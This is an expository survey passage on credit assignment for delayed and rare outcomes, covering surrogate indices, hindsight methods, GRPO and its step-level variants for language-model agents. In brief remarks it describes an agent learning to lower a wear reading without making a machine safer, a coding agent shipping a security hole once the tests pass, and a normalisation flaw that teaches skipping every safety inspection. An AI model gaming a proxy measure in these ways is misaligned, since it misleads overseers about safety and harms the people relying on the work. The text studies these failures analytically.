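### Surrogates

Medicine and economics have long used the same idea. A heart drug trial may measure blood pressure because heart attacks take years to appear. Blood pressure is then a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of a later outcome it helps predict. The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed the surrogate index, which combines several early measurements into one forecast of the later outcome.

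The method uses two sets of data. Older records, which include the final outcome Y, provide the average outcome for each combination of surrogates S and background characteristics X:

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

A new experiment then assigns a treatment at random and measures S, without waiting for Y. If the groups have the same background characteristics on average, the estimated long-term effect is the difference in average μ:

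effect = E[μ(S, X) | treated] − E[μ(S, X) | untreated]

In the inspection example, S is the wear reading, and μ is 1.37% after a high reading and 0.033% after a normal one. The treatment is skipping the inspection, and its estimated effect is 0.2 percentage points, as before.

Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, point out that a surrogate index resembles a learned value function. The main difference they see is how much detail each uses. Economists usually choose a few surrogates by hand, whereas reinforcement learning researchers tend to feed a large description of the state into a neural network.

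*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions under which the index gives the right answer. Unconfoundedness holds if the experimenter assigns the treatment at random. Surrogacy means the treatment provides no further information about Y once S and X are known. Comparability means the relation between S, X and Y is the same in the old records as in the new experiment.

Surrogacy fails if skipping an inspection also lets a crack grow that doesn't affect the wear reading. If wear accounts for only half of the added risk, the added risk estimated from the index will be 0.1 percentage points, or 1 unit of expected loss. Skipping saves 1 unit, so it will appear to break even but will lose 1 unit on average. More wear readings would make the agent more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

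The agent's own behaviour can make new cases no longer comparable to past ones. If it starts to replace parts whenever the wear reading is high, a high reading will no longer predict failure as it did in the records. It might also learn to lower the reading without making the machine any safer. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from online platforms. Even if activity on day 7 predicted activity on day 60 in past experiments, a team could raise day-7 activity by sending users a notification every seven days, and the old relation would no longer hold.

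The records can also be misleading before anyone acts on them. Heavily loaded machines may show more wear and also fail more often for reasons unrelated to wear, which would make wear look more dangerous than it is. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on advertising at the internet radio service Pandora, in which estimates from observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

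### When an early measure points the wrong way

Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, where a typical experiment ends long before the outcome the company cares about. In one of their cases, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that demote low-quality content, such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

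A surrogate index based on the first month's activity would have favoured the worse feed. Early activity normally predicts later activity, but here the change also had a slow effect that didn't show in the first month's data.

Reversals like this seem to be unusual. In an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Most of the experts in the workshop thought that reversals are rare and that the published literature exaggerates them because they make interesting stories. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the same measure.

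This is good evidence about ordinary product changes but weaker evidence about delayed harm. A comparison that stops at two months can't detect an effect that reverses after a year. Companies also tend to end an experiment early if it is going badly, so few of the long-running ones involve obvious harm. The workshop also found that reversals concentrate in particular areas, including content quality and aggressive monetisation, where a company can gain now in ways that worsen its users' later behaviour.

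A better choice of early measures can help. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies for a subscription business by their effect on revenue over 18 months. From the second month on, estimates from a surrogate index, which forecasts the long-term outcome from early data, were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual 18-month revenue. But early revenue was a poor goal in itself, because a policy that maximised it over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing one.

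### Podcast recommendations at Spotify

The audio service Spotify uses long-term values in its podcast recommendations. Its earlier system recommended the show that a user was most likely to try. Maystre and colleagues added a forecast of how many days the user would come back to that show in the following two months. For a show that the user has never heard, the value of a recommendation is roughly

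P(user tries the show) × (1 + expected number of return days)

If 10% of users try a show and come back on two more days, recommending it is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 listening days, counting the first day. If 5% try another show and come back on ten more days, recommending that one is worth 0.05 × 11 = 0.55. The earlier system would have recommended the first show.

In one randomised test, the new method raised average listening time from recommendations by 81% over 60 days. The formula works partly because it tracks only the recommended show, which removes most of the noise in a user's total listening. That total depends on thousands of things over two months, and Maystre and colleagues compare measuring one recommendation's effect on it to measuring the effect of a single unhealthy meal on lifetime health. Their offline experiments suggest that the formula's structure reduced the data needed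 by a factor of up to 120,000.

The simplified model makes a surrogacy assumption, treating a user who has just tried a show the same whether they found it through a recommendation or a search. It also ignores the possibility that one show takes time away from another, although a larger test found that podcast listening rose overall.

New shows were still a problem because their 60-day results took 60 days to arrive. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) updated the forecast for each show daily as listening data came in. They tested the method in a simulation with 200 shows and real listening records. An algorithm that chose shows based on whether listeners returned the next day made poor recommendations throughout. One that used only complete results did about as badly until day 60, then improved. The algorithm with daily forecasts did only slightly worse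 than a hypothetical one that was given all 60 days of data at once.

This advantage depended on what the method had learned from older podcasts about how early listening relates to later listening. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that knowledge with an uninformative starting guess, the method did about as badly as waiting. Similarly, 72 trials are enough in the inspection example only if earlier records show how wear relates to failure. After a two-month test involving hundreds of millions of users, Spotify adopted the daily forecasts for its podcast recommendations.

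### The cost of checking a surrogate

Podcasts are a favourable case because Spotify sees a great many 60-day results and can keep checking its forecasts against them. The workshop's experts agreed that a company can't validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments. They also thought a surrogate generally works only for the kind of change it has been tested on, so evidence from notifications may not apply to a new ranking algorithm.

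This check requires many trials and a long wait when failures are rare. If wear carries only half of the added risk, the index might give 0.1 percentage points when the true figure is 0.2. Detecting that difference would take about 31,000 trials per option and a 200-day wait for the failures, which is the experiment the wear reading was supposed to replace. The experiment may still be worth running if its result supports many later decisions about similar machines. If the failure has never happened, there are no records from which to learn the link between wear and failure.

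## Can an agent work out afterwards which action mattered?

A hindsight method uses a known outcome to reassess the actions that came before it, whereas a value function estimates the outcome in advance. After a machine fails, for example, the agent can look back over 200 days of decisions and estimate how much the skipped inspection contributed. Researchers worked out the main ideas between 2017 and 2023, mostly on small simulated tasks and video games, and newer methods for language-model agents build on them.

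### Relabelling a failure as a success

If a hockey player shoots at the net and misses to the right, a standard learning algorithm would learn almost nothing from the miss, although the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses this observation to train an agent whose policy and value function take a goal as an extra input. After each episode, the agent stores every step twice, once with the goal it was pursuing and once with the goal it reached, for which the episode counts as a success. Storing the second copy is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do.

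The simplest test used a row of switches. Each action flips one switch, and the agent gets a penalty of 1 per step until it matches a random target pattern. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that acts at random practically never succeeds. A standard method solved the task with up to 13 switches, and adding relabelling raised that to 50. The agent learned how to reach the patterns it happened to produce, and this also helped it reach patterns it had never seen.

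Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box into the air. The only feedback was whether the object was at its target. The standard method failed at all three tasks, but with relabelling it solved them almost perfectly. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after retraining with noise added to the box's measured position.

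Relabelling helps much less with harms. If no machine has ever failed, every episode ended with a working machine, whether or not the agent inspected it. The agent can relabel these episodes as successes at keeping the machine working, but it learns nothing about failure from doing so.

Relabelling can also mislead when chance plays a large part. Suppose the agent relabels episodes in which a machine failed as successes at breaking the machine. Every relabelled episode reaches that goal by construction, including those in which the agent inspected. An agent that learned about the goal only from these episodes would conclude that both actions reliably break the machine. It would miss the difference between a 0.3% and a 0.1% failure rate, because measuring those rates also requires the episodes without a failure. A robot arm mostly avoids this problem because the same push has nearly the same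 result each time.

### Paying each step for the change in the forecast

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) redistributes the reward across the steps of an episode without changing the goal. It trains a neural network on completed episodes to forecast the return, updating the forecast at every step. Each step then receives the change in the forecast as its reward, in place of a single reward at the end.

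In the inspection example, if we count only losses from failure, a well-trained network would forecast −2 units before the agent decides. If the agent skips the inspection, the forecast falls to −3, so skipping receives a credit of −1. A high wear reading on day 10 lowers the forecast to −13.7, so that step receives −10.7. If the machine fails on day 200, the last step receives the remaining −986.3.

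If the forecast is accurate, the agent can judge each action by its immediate reward, because later rewards cancel out on average. After a high reading, for example, there is a 1.37% chance of a further −986.3 and a 98.63% chance of getting 13.7 back. Skipping now loses 1 unit every time, whereas under the original reward it lost 1,000 units in three cases out of 1,000. If the forecast is poor, RUDDER adds the difference from the actual return at the end. Each episode keeps its original total, so the best policy stays the same, but learning is slower.

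The network still has to learn that the forecast should be −3 after a skip and −1 after an inspection. Without a wear reading, it can learn this only from the failures, so the agent needs as many trials as before.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues motivated their method with a theorem about temporal-difference learning. Suppose all values start at 0 and the only reward comes at the end of the episode. The value of an action i steps before the end then gets its first update no earlier than episode i, and the size of that update is

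αⁱ⁺¹ × reward

In the earlier four-state chain, where the learning rate α was 0.5, this gives 0.06 for the first state on the fourth pass. For a state 50 steps before the end, the first update would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the reward. With λ-returns, the reward affects earlier states sooner, but its effect still shrinks by a factor of γλ per step.

They conclude from this that temporal-difference learning needs exponentially more updates as the delay grows. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it covers only the first update, and later updates are larger. The earlier 200-state chain needed about 400 passes to get halfway, which is slow but far from exponential. But Arjona-Medina and colleagues exclude such fixed sequences and make their claim for agents that take random routes.

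In a task called The Choice, which tests the effect of delay, the first action decides whether the agent earns a bonus. The agent then moves at random between charged and neutral states. Visits to charged states raise or lower the final reward by an amount that averages zero, and the agent receives the whole reward at the end. The table gives the number of episodes each method needed to learn the right first action, averaged over 100 runs. Q-learning is a temporal-difference method that learns Q(s, a).

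| Delay (steps) | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |
| 50 | 3,884 | 73,243 | – |

RUDDER's figure hardly changes with the delay. The Monte Carlo figure grows roughly in proportion to it, as expected if each extra step adds independent noise. Q-learning is by far the slowest, but its figure grows more slowly than exponentially. It rose by a factor of 1.74 between delays of 10 and 15. If it had kept rising by that factor with every five extra steps, it would have reached about 1.9 million at a delay of 40, but the actual figure was about 467,000.

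The Choice task suits RUDDER because the record of each episode includes everything that adds noise to the return. The network can learn how much each visit to a charged state adds, and what remains is the bonus for the first action. It couldn't do this if the noise came from something unrecorded.

A network that receives a whole episode can also miss the action that mattered, a problem that Arjona-Medina and colleagues call explaining away. For example, if a ledger shows the balance after every transaction, a network can predict the final balance perfectly from the last line, so it need not learn which transactions produced it. RUDDER therefore gives its network the changes between consecutive steps, which is like showing it the transactions without the balances. In the machine example, this alone would not be enough, because the breakdown on day 200 is itself a change and accounts for the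 whole loss. The network attributes part of the loss to skipping only because it also has to make a forecast on day 0, before the breakdown appears in its input.

Adding RUDDER to a standard method gave higher final scores in 29 of 52 Atari games and lower ones in 23. The improvement was clearer in four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues picked for their delayed rewards. In Bowling, RUDDER moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball. The researchers acknowledge that the network has trouble with very long sequences and can produce spurious rewards. In the Atari experiments, it processed chunks of 500 frames, so it could not pass credit back to an action in an earlier chunk.

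### Working backwards from the outcome

RUDDER still forecasts forwards, one step at a time. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, reversed the direction of the prediction. Given the outcome, how likely is it that the agent had taken a particular action? They write this probability as h(a|s, z), where z is the return, and compare it with π(a|s), the probability that the policy gave to the action beforehand. The share of the return that they credit to the action is

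1 − π(a|s) / h(a|s, z)

The factor is 0 if the outcome provides no information about the action, because h then equals π, and positive if the action made the outcome more likely. The action's advantage is exactly the average of the factor times the return over the episodes in which the agent took the action.

Suppose the agent faces 2,000 inspections and skips half of them. On average, three machines fail after a skip and one fails after an inspection, so 75% of failures follow a skip. Counting only the delayed harm, the factor for skipping after a failure is

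1 − 0.5/0.75 = 1/3

A skip leads to a failure with probability 0.003, and a failure has a return of −1,000. When the machine keeps working the return is 0 and adds nothing. The expected credit is therefore

Skip: 0.003 × 1/3 × (−1,000) = −1
Inspect: 0.001 × (1 − 0.5/0.25) × (−1,000) = +1

These match the true advantages when only failures count. Skipping also saves one unit, which is half a unit more than the policy saves on average, and including that difference brings the advantage of skipping back to −0.5.

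The method compares skipping with the agent's usual policy, which itself skips half the time. Skipping therefore gets only a third of the blame, even though an inspection would have prevented two of every three failures that followed a skip.

The factor also doesn't show which two failures the agent caused, so all three get the same blame. This is enough to improve a policy, which needs only the average effect, but not to determine who was responsible for a particular accident.

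The method also needs nearly as much data as a direct comparison, because the agent has to learn from experience that 75% of failures follow a skip. Under the earlier conventions, telling 75% from 50% takes about 29 failures. At one failure per 500 trials, that is about 14,500 trials, compared with 15,600 for a direct comparison.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also have a version that works backwards from a later state, which can save data if an informative state comes early. In the inspection example, 80% of high wear readings follow a skip. The agent would need about 19 high readings, or roughly 150 trials, to establish that skipping raises wear. But it would still need to learn how likely failure is after a high reading.

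Both versions turn credit assignment into supervised learning, in which a network predicts a known label (here, the action the agent took). Predicting an action is often easier than predicting the future, since there are usually far fewer actions than states. The approach also lets an agent learn about actions it did not take. In one test, every state in a chain offered a shortcut to the goal that the agent seldom used. The state-based version could improve its estimate of the shortcut from episodes in which the agent took the long way round, and it learned to use the shortcut sooner than a standard method.

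In another test, the first choice determined the final reward, but the agent then passed through a series of states that all looked alike and received random rewards along the way. The state-based version handled this noise best. The return-based version did about as well as the standard method, because it had to learn the distribution of the random rewards, which were part of the return. In a different task where the experimenters hid the states, the state-based version failed, while the return-based version still helped.

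In practice, h is hard to estimate. An agent that has seen four failures has a 32% chance that all of them followed a skip. It would then estimate h for inspecting as 0, which makes the factor undefined because it divides by h. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning these probabilities from limited data as an open question, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) is a later attempt to make the ratio more stable.

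Long delays also cause problems because h depends on the policy. If the agent now skips only 10% of inspections, 25% of failures will follow a skip and the correct factor is 0.6. An agent that still used the old figure of 75% would get 0.87 and overstate the harm of skipping by almost half. When failures take 200 days to appear, even the latest ones reflect a policy that is at least 200 days old. The agent therefore needs to store how likely it was to skip when it made each decision.

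### Separating an action from luck

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a soccer game to show what a better baseline could do. Alice, who is new to soccer, plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. A standard method would make all of Alice's actions in the game more likely. Before the game, Alice doesn't know how good Megan is and might expect to win half the time. Afterwards she knows, and can compare the result with what she would expect from a team that includes Megan. Her team was likely to win anyway, so her own play gets little credit.

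In their method, the credit for an action is

G − V(s, Φ)

where G is the return and Φ is information from later in the episode. The baseline V(s, Φ) is the expected return for someone who knows Φ. Mesnard and colleagues prove that this leaves the average policy update unchanged as long as Φ is independent of the action, given the state. They also prove that the credit varies no more around zero than it would with an ordinary baseline.

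Suppose that power surges cause all the failures an inspection can't prevent, and that a meter records each surge. When a surge destroys a machine, the baseline is −1,000, so the credit is 0 whether the agent inspected or skipped. The agent then only has to compare a failure rate of 0.2% after a skip with a rate of 0 after an inspection. Removing luck in this way halves the number of trials needed, to about 3,900 per option. The number is still large because skipping rarely causes a failure.

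Without the condition on Φ, the agent could treat its own mistakes as bad luck. Skipping inspections makes worn parts break more often. If the agent also put "a worn part broke" into Φ, the baseline would again be −1,000 after such a failure, and skipping would get no blame for it.

Mesnard and colleagues train a network to learn Φ from the whole episode, so that Φ helps predict the return. A second network predicts the agent's action from Φ, and the first is penalized whenever Φ makes that prediction better than the policy's own probabilities would allow. In a simple test with noisy rewards, this method kept working at noise levels that badly hurt a standard one. However, it did worse with almost no noise than with more noise, because Φ still contained some information about the action and the method therefore attributed part of the action's effect to chance.

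In a harder test, the agent can pick up a key in the first room, collects apples in the second, and earns 1 unit of reward in the third if it has the key to open the door. The ten apples are all worth the same amount within an episode, either 1 or 10 units each. Collecting them all therefore earns 10 or 100 units, and this variation makes the single unit from the door hard to detect. If both values are equally likely, detecting it by comparing returns with and without the key would take about 32,000 episodes of each. A standard method needed about 3 billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time. Counterfactual credit assignment learned to open the door quickly and reliably because it could account for the apples' value, which is visible afterwards and does not depend on picking up the key.

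Both versions of hindsight credit assignment did worse than the new method on this task. They also struggled when every apple was worth 1 unit, a setting that the standard method solved perfectly. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned probabilities may be the cause.

These results depend on the agent observing the source of the luck. If nobody records the power surges, the agent cannot subtract their effect. An outside event can affect every machine in a region without appearing in any individual machine's record.

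### Crediting actions for a reward

A later state can contain too much information as well as too little. Suppose the machine's final state includes a service log that lists every skipped inspection. Anyone who sees the log knows whether the agent skipped, so h is 1 for the action it took and 0 for the other. The state-based version of hindsight credit assignment then gives the whole loss to the action the agent took. This is the same as the Monte Carlo method of averaging returns for each action, and it is just as noisy.

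Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, addressed this problem with counterfactual contribution analysis, or COCOA. They measure how an action contributes to a reward, whatever state the reward arrives in. Meulemans and colleagues pose the question as whether the agent would still have reached the reward if it had acted differently. The weight that an action receives has the form

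h(a|s, reward) / π(a|s) − 1

For a failure, this is 0.75/0.5 − 1 = 0.5 for skipping and 0.25/0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for inspecting. The service log no longer matters, because the loss is 1,000 units whatever the log contains. Every failure lowers the credit of skipping by 500 and raises that of inspecting by 500, whichever the agent did. With one failure per 500 trials, the average credits are again −1 and +1.

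COCOA also treats each reward separately, so the random rewards that caused problems for the return-based version don't affect the credit for an unrelated loss. The agent can use a learned description of the rewarding event instead of the reward's value, which helps when two different events have the same reward. According to *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), this reduces the spurious credit that comes from using states, but COCOA still depends on a learned model for its counterfactual estimates.

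Working out which action mattered in a single episode depends on frequencies across many episodes. Knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from causal contribution, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* raises this concern about a recent hindsight method for language-model agents.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, devised a small test of this distinction. The agent's first action leads to either a skill branch, where the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, or a luck branch, where a coin flip determines it. None of the earlier methods they tested, including RUDDER, hindsight credit assignment, counterfactual credit assignment and COCOA, gave what they consider the right credit to both actions.

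Part of this disagreement is about what credit should mean. If the agent acts at random, both branches give an average reward of 0.5, so the first action has an advantage of zero. Li and colleagues still want the first action to get more credit when it leads to a win by skill, because the last action could only matter on that branch. Their method simulates what would have happened with different combinations of actions, keeping the observed events wherever the simulated episode matches the real one. It then divides the result among the actions using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's gains. The method learned faster than the older methods on the small tasks they tried, but it requires a way to simulate the alternatives.

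### Getting the outcome into the record

All of these methods assign credit for an outcome that has already happened, so they can't help an agent that has never seen a failure. Even after skipping 100 inspections, an agent has probably seen none. Hindsight credit assignment then has no data from which to estimate h, and nothing trains RUDDER's network to lower its forecast after a skip.

Someone also has to record the outcome equally well after each action. Suppose sites that skip inspections report only a third of their failures, while other sites report all of them. The reported failure rate would then be 0.1% for both groups. Half of the reported failures would follow a skip, so the factor would be 0 and skipping would look harmless.

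Finally, someone has to match the record of the outcome to the episode that produced it. In a simulation this happens automatically, because the episode continues until the reward arrives. A deployed agent's episode often ends much earlier. When a coding agent leaves a security hole, its episode may end as soon as the tests pass, and a later break-in will be recorded in another organisation's incident report. For the agent to learn from the break-in, someone would have to trace the hole to a particular change, find the episode in which the agent made that change, and still have the record of what the agent saw at the time.

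Errors in this step weaken what the agent learns, even when it has plenty of data. If the agent attributes half of the machine failures to the wrong machine at random, the share that appears to follow a skip falls from 75% to 62.5%, and the expected credit of skipping changes from −1 to −0.5. The smaller penalty cancels the half-unit advantage from the saving, so skipping would look as good as inspecting no matter how many failures the agent had recorded.

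## How do language-model agents learn from one score at the end of a long task?

A language-model agent trying to fix a bug may read files, edit code and run tests for dozens of turns before an automatic check returns a single score, 1 if the fix works and 0 if it doesn't. The usual way to train on such scores is to compare attempts with each other and give every part of an attempt the same credit, without using a value function or a hindsight method.

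### One score for a whole attempt

The Chinese AI lab DeepSeek introduced this method in 2024 as group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times from the same starting point, and a checker scores each attempt. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is its score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. If two of eight attempts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. Training then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in a successful attempt more likely, and every token in a failed one less likely. All tokens in an attempt get the same advantage.

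GRPO uses the group mean in place of a learned value function. According to *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a value network about as large as the model takes a lot of memory and can make training unstable. But the group mean estimates the agent's expected score only at the start of the task. Suppose half of all attempts to fix a bug succeed. In one attempt, the agent finds the cause early, which raises its chance of success to 90%, and then deletes a file it needs and fails. The correct advantages are +0.4 for finding the cause and −0.9 for deleting the file, but GRPO gives both actions −1.

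Such errors mostly cancel over many attempts, because finding the cause is more common in successful attempts than in failed ones. Until they do, they add noise, and long tasks have more steps for it to affect. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, which reviews 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026, gives typical lengths for several kinds of task:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
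| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition maths | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Household and shopping simulations (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

In one SWE-bench setup, the average attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. GRPO spreads a single number over all of them.

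### Groups in which every score is the same

If all eight attempts fail, each score equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed. For a success rate p and groups of size G, the probability that a group teaches nothing is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a task, the chance that all eight attempts in a group succeed or all eight fail is 92%. That chance falls to 43% at a success rate of 10% and to under 1% at 50%, then rises back to 92% at 99%. At 1%, the model needs about 13 groups on average, or just over 100 attempts, to get one group with both a success and a failure. If each attempt takes 131,000 tokens, that is nearly 14 million tokens. A larger group helps, but it would need 69 attempts to have an even chance of including a success.

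Developers can avoid much of this waste by choosing tasks that the model solves about half the time. They can't do the same with accidents, because an agent that caused an accident in half of its attempts would be unacceptable.

Dividing by σ causes a different problem for rare harms. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, warn that it produces disproportionately large updates from groups whose scores barely vary. Suppose GRPO trains the agent that looks after machines, using groups of eight similar machines, and the agent inspects four machines in each group and skips the other four. In 98.4% of groups no machine fails. The skips then score 1 for the saved effort and the inspections score 0, which gives advantages of +1 and −1.

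When a machine fails after a skipped inspection, that skip gets an advantage of −2.65, the lowest possible in a group of eight, whether the failure loses 1,000 units or a million. Averaged over many groups, skipping has an advantage of about +0.98, although its true advantage is −0.5. More machines would not correct this, so the agent would learn to skip every inspection. Without the division, the average is the correct −0.5, though estimating it still takes a great many machines. Feng and colleagues tested a version without the division on ordinary tasks, and it did better on some of the harder ones.

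### How much information does one score contain?

Language models first learn by pretraining, in which they predict the next token of existing text and get feedback on every token. In the essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that pretraining provides at most 16 bits of information per token early on, and about 3 bits for most of the process. A pass-or-fail score at the end of a task provides at most one bit for the whole attempt, which can run to more than 10,000 tokens for reasoning and a million for agent tasks.

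The score contains a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. For a success rate p, the average information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail score gives an average of 1 bit of information per attempt at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. A model that succeeds at 1% of million-token tasks therefore gets roughly 40 million times less information per token than it did in late pretraining.

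Training on final scores has greatly improved models' reasoning and their work as agents, which is surprising given these figures. The best explanation is that the information in a score is directly relevant to the task. A score on a bug fix is about fixing bugs, while most of what a model learns from predicting a web page is not. Pretraining has also already taught the model most of what it needs. If the model has 1,000 ways to approach a task, picking out the best one takes only about 10 bits, whereas learning a programming language from pass-or-fail scores would take vastly more.

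Ord acknowledges that some bits are more useful than others, and that the figures are upper limits that a model may not reach in either kind of training. Developers can also raise the limit by awarding partial credit. Ord guesses that the shortage of information makes models narrow, so that a model can become very good at the tasks it trains on without improving much at others.

The two positions are compatible. Each score carries few bits, so learning from scratch by trial and error takes many attempts, and a model has to succeed occasionally before this training can help it. A capable model can still improve quickly from a modest number of scores because each bit can be valuable. That fast improvement depends on the score mostly reflecting what the agent did. In the inspection example, whether a machine fails contains about 0.02 bits of information, and only about 2% of that concerns whether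 the agent skipped the inspection, while the rest reflects which machines failed by chance.

Ord's follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used charts published by OpenAI to compare two ways of improving a reasoning model. Raising a score on a mathematics benchmark from 20% to 80% took about 100 times more computing power through longer reasoning, and about 10,000 times more through reinforcement learning. Ord expected another jump or two beyond GPT-5 before further gains from reinforcement learning became too expensive.

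Models have learned to do longer tasks despite a low information rate. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Ord's first essay, from October 2025, METR had found that this horizon was doubling every seven months, and OpenAI's o3 model had reached about 1.5 hours.

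These figures don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of better pretraining or longer reasoning. They also measure the length of the work rather than the delay before feedback. A programming task that takes a person many hours can be tested within minutes of the last edit.

### Comparing actions taken in the same situation

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 keep the comparison between attempts but try to give each step its own credit. Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, relies on the fact that attempts at the same task often pass through the same situation, such as the same page of search results. It collects every action that the agent took on that page, across all eight attempts, and compares the returns that followed. The advantage of a step is then

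A = A(attempt) + ω × A(step)

where the first term is the GRPO advantage, the second comes from the comparison on that page, and ω, which Feng and colleagues set to 1, determines how much the second term counts.

In one example, an agent shopping online clicks on the second item in a list, sees that it is wrong, goes back, clicks on the first item and buys it. In another attempt, it goes to the next page of results instead and never finds the right product. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 for the purchase, the click on the first item has a return of 0.95, the click on the second has 0.86, and the move to the next page has 0. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. This ranks the three actions correctly, whereas GRPO would have given the two clicks the same credit. But the wrong click still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from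 it, and that advantage is lower than the right click's only because of the discount.

Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away, and on WebShop, a simulated shop with over a million products. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. It succeeded on 90.8% of ALFWorld tasks with GiGPO and 77.6% with GRPO. On WebShop, the success rates were 72.8% with GiGPO and 66.1% with GRPO. GiGPO reached 75.2% on WebShop without the division by σ. Its additional calculations took about half a second of a six-minute training step.

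The method works well here partly because the environments are small. More than 65% of the situations in ALFWorld came up more than once within a group, and early in training this was often because the agent was repeating loops of actions. If no situation comes up twice, there is nothing to compare and GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest grouping similar situations, but two situations might look alike and differ in something important, such as a worn part that no sensor detects.

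### Scoring earlier steps with the outcome in view

Harutyunyan and colleagues' hindsight method measures how much more likely an action looks once the outcome is known. An agent that writes sentences has a practically unlimited number of possible actions, so it can't learn these probabilities by counting. Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, uses the language model itself to estimate them. After a successful attempt, HCAPO adds the outcome to the prompt and computes the probability the model assigns to each action it took. This step generates no new text, so it takes only about 8% of the training time.

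The original formula would divide this probability by the one the action had before the outcome was known. HCAPO instead divides it by the average for the whole attempt:

ρₜ = h(aₜ) / average of h over the attempt

The original formula and HCAPO's version can rank the same steps in opposite orders. Suppose the probability of opening a product page is 0.9 whether or not the outcome is known, while the probability of choosing an unusual search term is 0.2 before the outcome is known and 0.6 afterwards. The original formula divides each step's later probability by its earlier one, giving 1 for the page and 3 for the search term, so the search term gets more credit. HCAPO instead divides the two later probabilities by their average, 0.75, giving 1.2 for the page and 0.8 for the search term. It therefore tends to reward steps that seem likely in a successful attempt, including those the agent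 would have taken anyway.

HCAPO nevertheless did about as well as GiGPO, with success rates of 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop. On WebShop, its agents needed about 5.8 steps per attempt, compared with 7.8 under GRPO, which suggests that the scores help remove redundant steps. They are less useful for finding mistakes, because HCAPO multiplies the ratio by the return, which is 0 for a failed attempt. The product is therefore 0 for every step in that attempt, including the one that caused the failure.

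A more recent method, *GraphHCA* (2026), estimates the hindsight ratio from the attempts themselves, without running the model again. By Bayes' rule, the ratio for a success is

P(success after taking action a in state s) / P(success from state s)

If 25% of the attempts that reach a page succeed, and 50% of the attempts that click the first item there succeed, the click has a ratio of 50% / 25% = 2. GraphHCA combines the attempts into a graph of states and calculates credit from each state's chance of success. Credit then no longer depends on the model's own assessment, but the estimates are reliable only if enough attempts pass through each state.

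### Rewarding progress towards a known answer

When an agent searches for the answer to a question, the people training it usually know the answer. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use this to measure progress after every tool call, such as a search or the opening of a document. They give the record so far to a frozen copy of the original model and compute how probable it finds the correct answer. If dₖ is the remaining gap after k tool calls (minus the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus 0.1), the value of the situation is

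V = log(d₀ / dₖ)

and each tool call gets the change in V as its credit. A search that halves the gap gets log 2, or 0.69, whether the gap falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.2 to 0.1. A search that turns up nothing useful gets about 0. The sum of these credits depends only on the first and last gaps, so the agent can't earn more by adding pointless searches.

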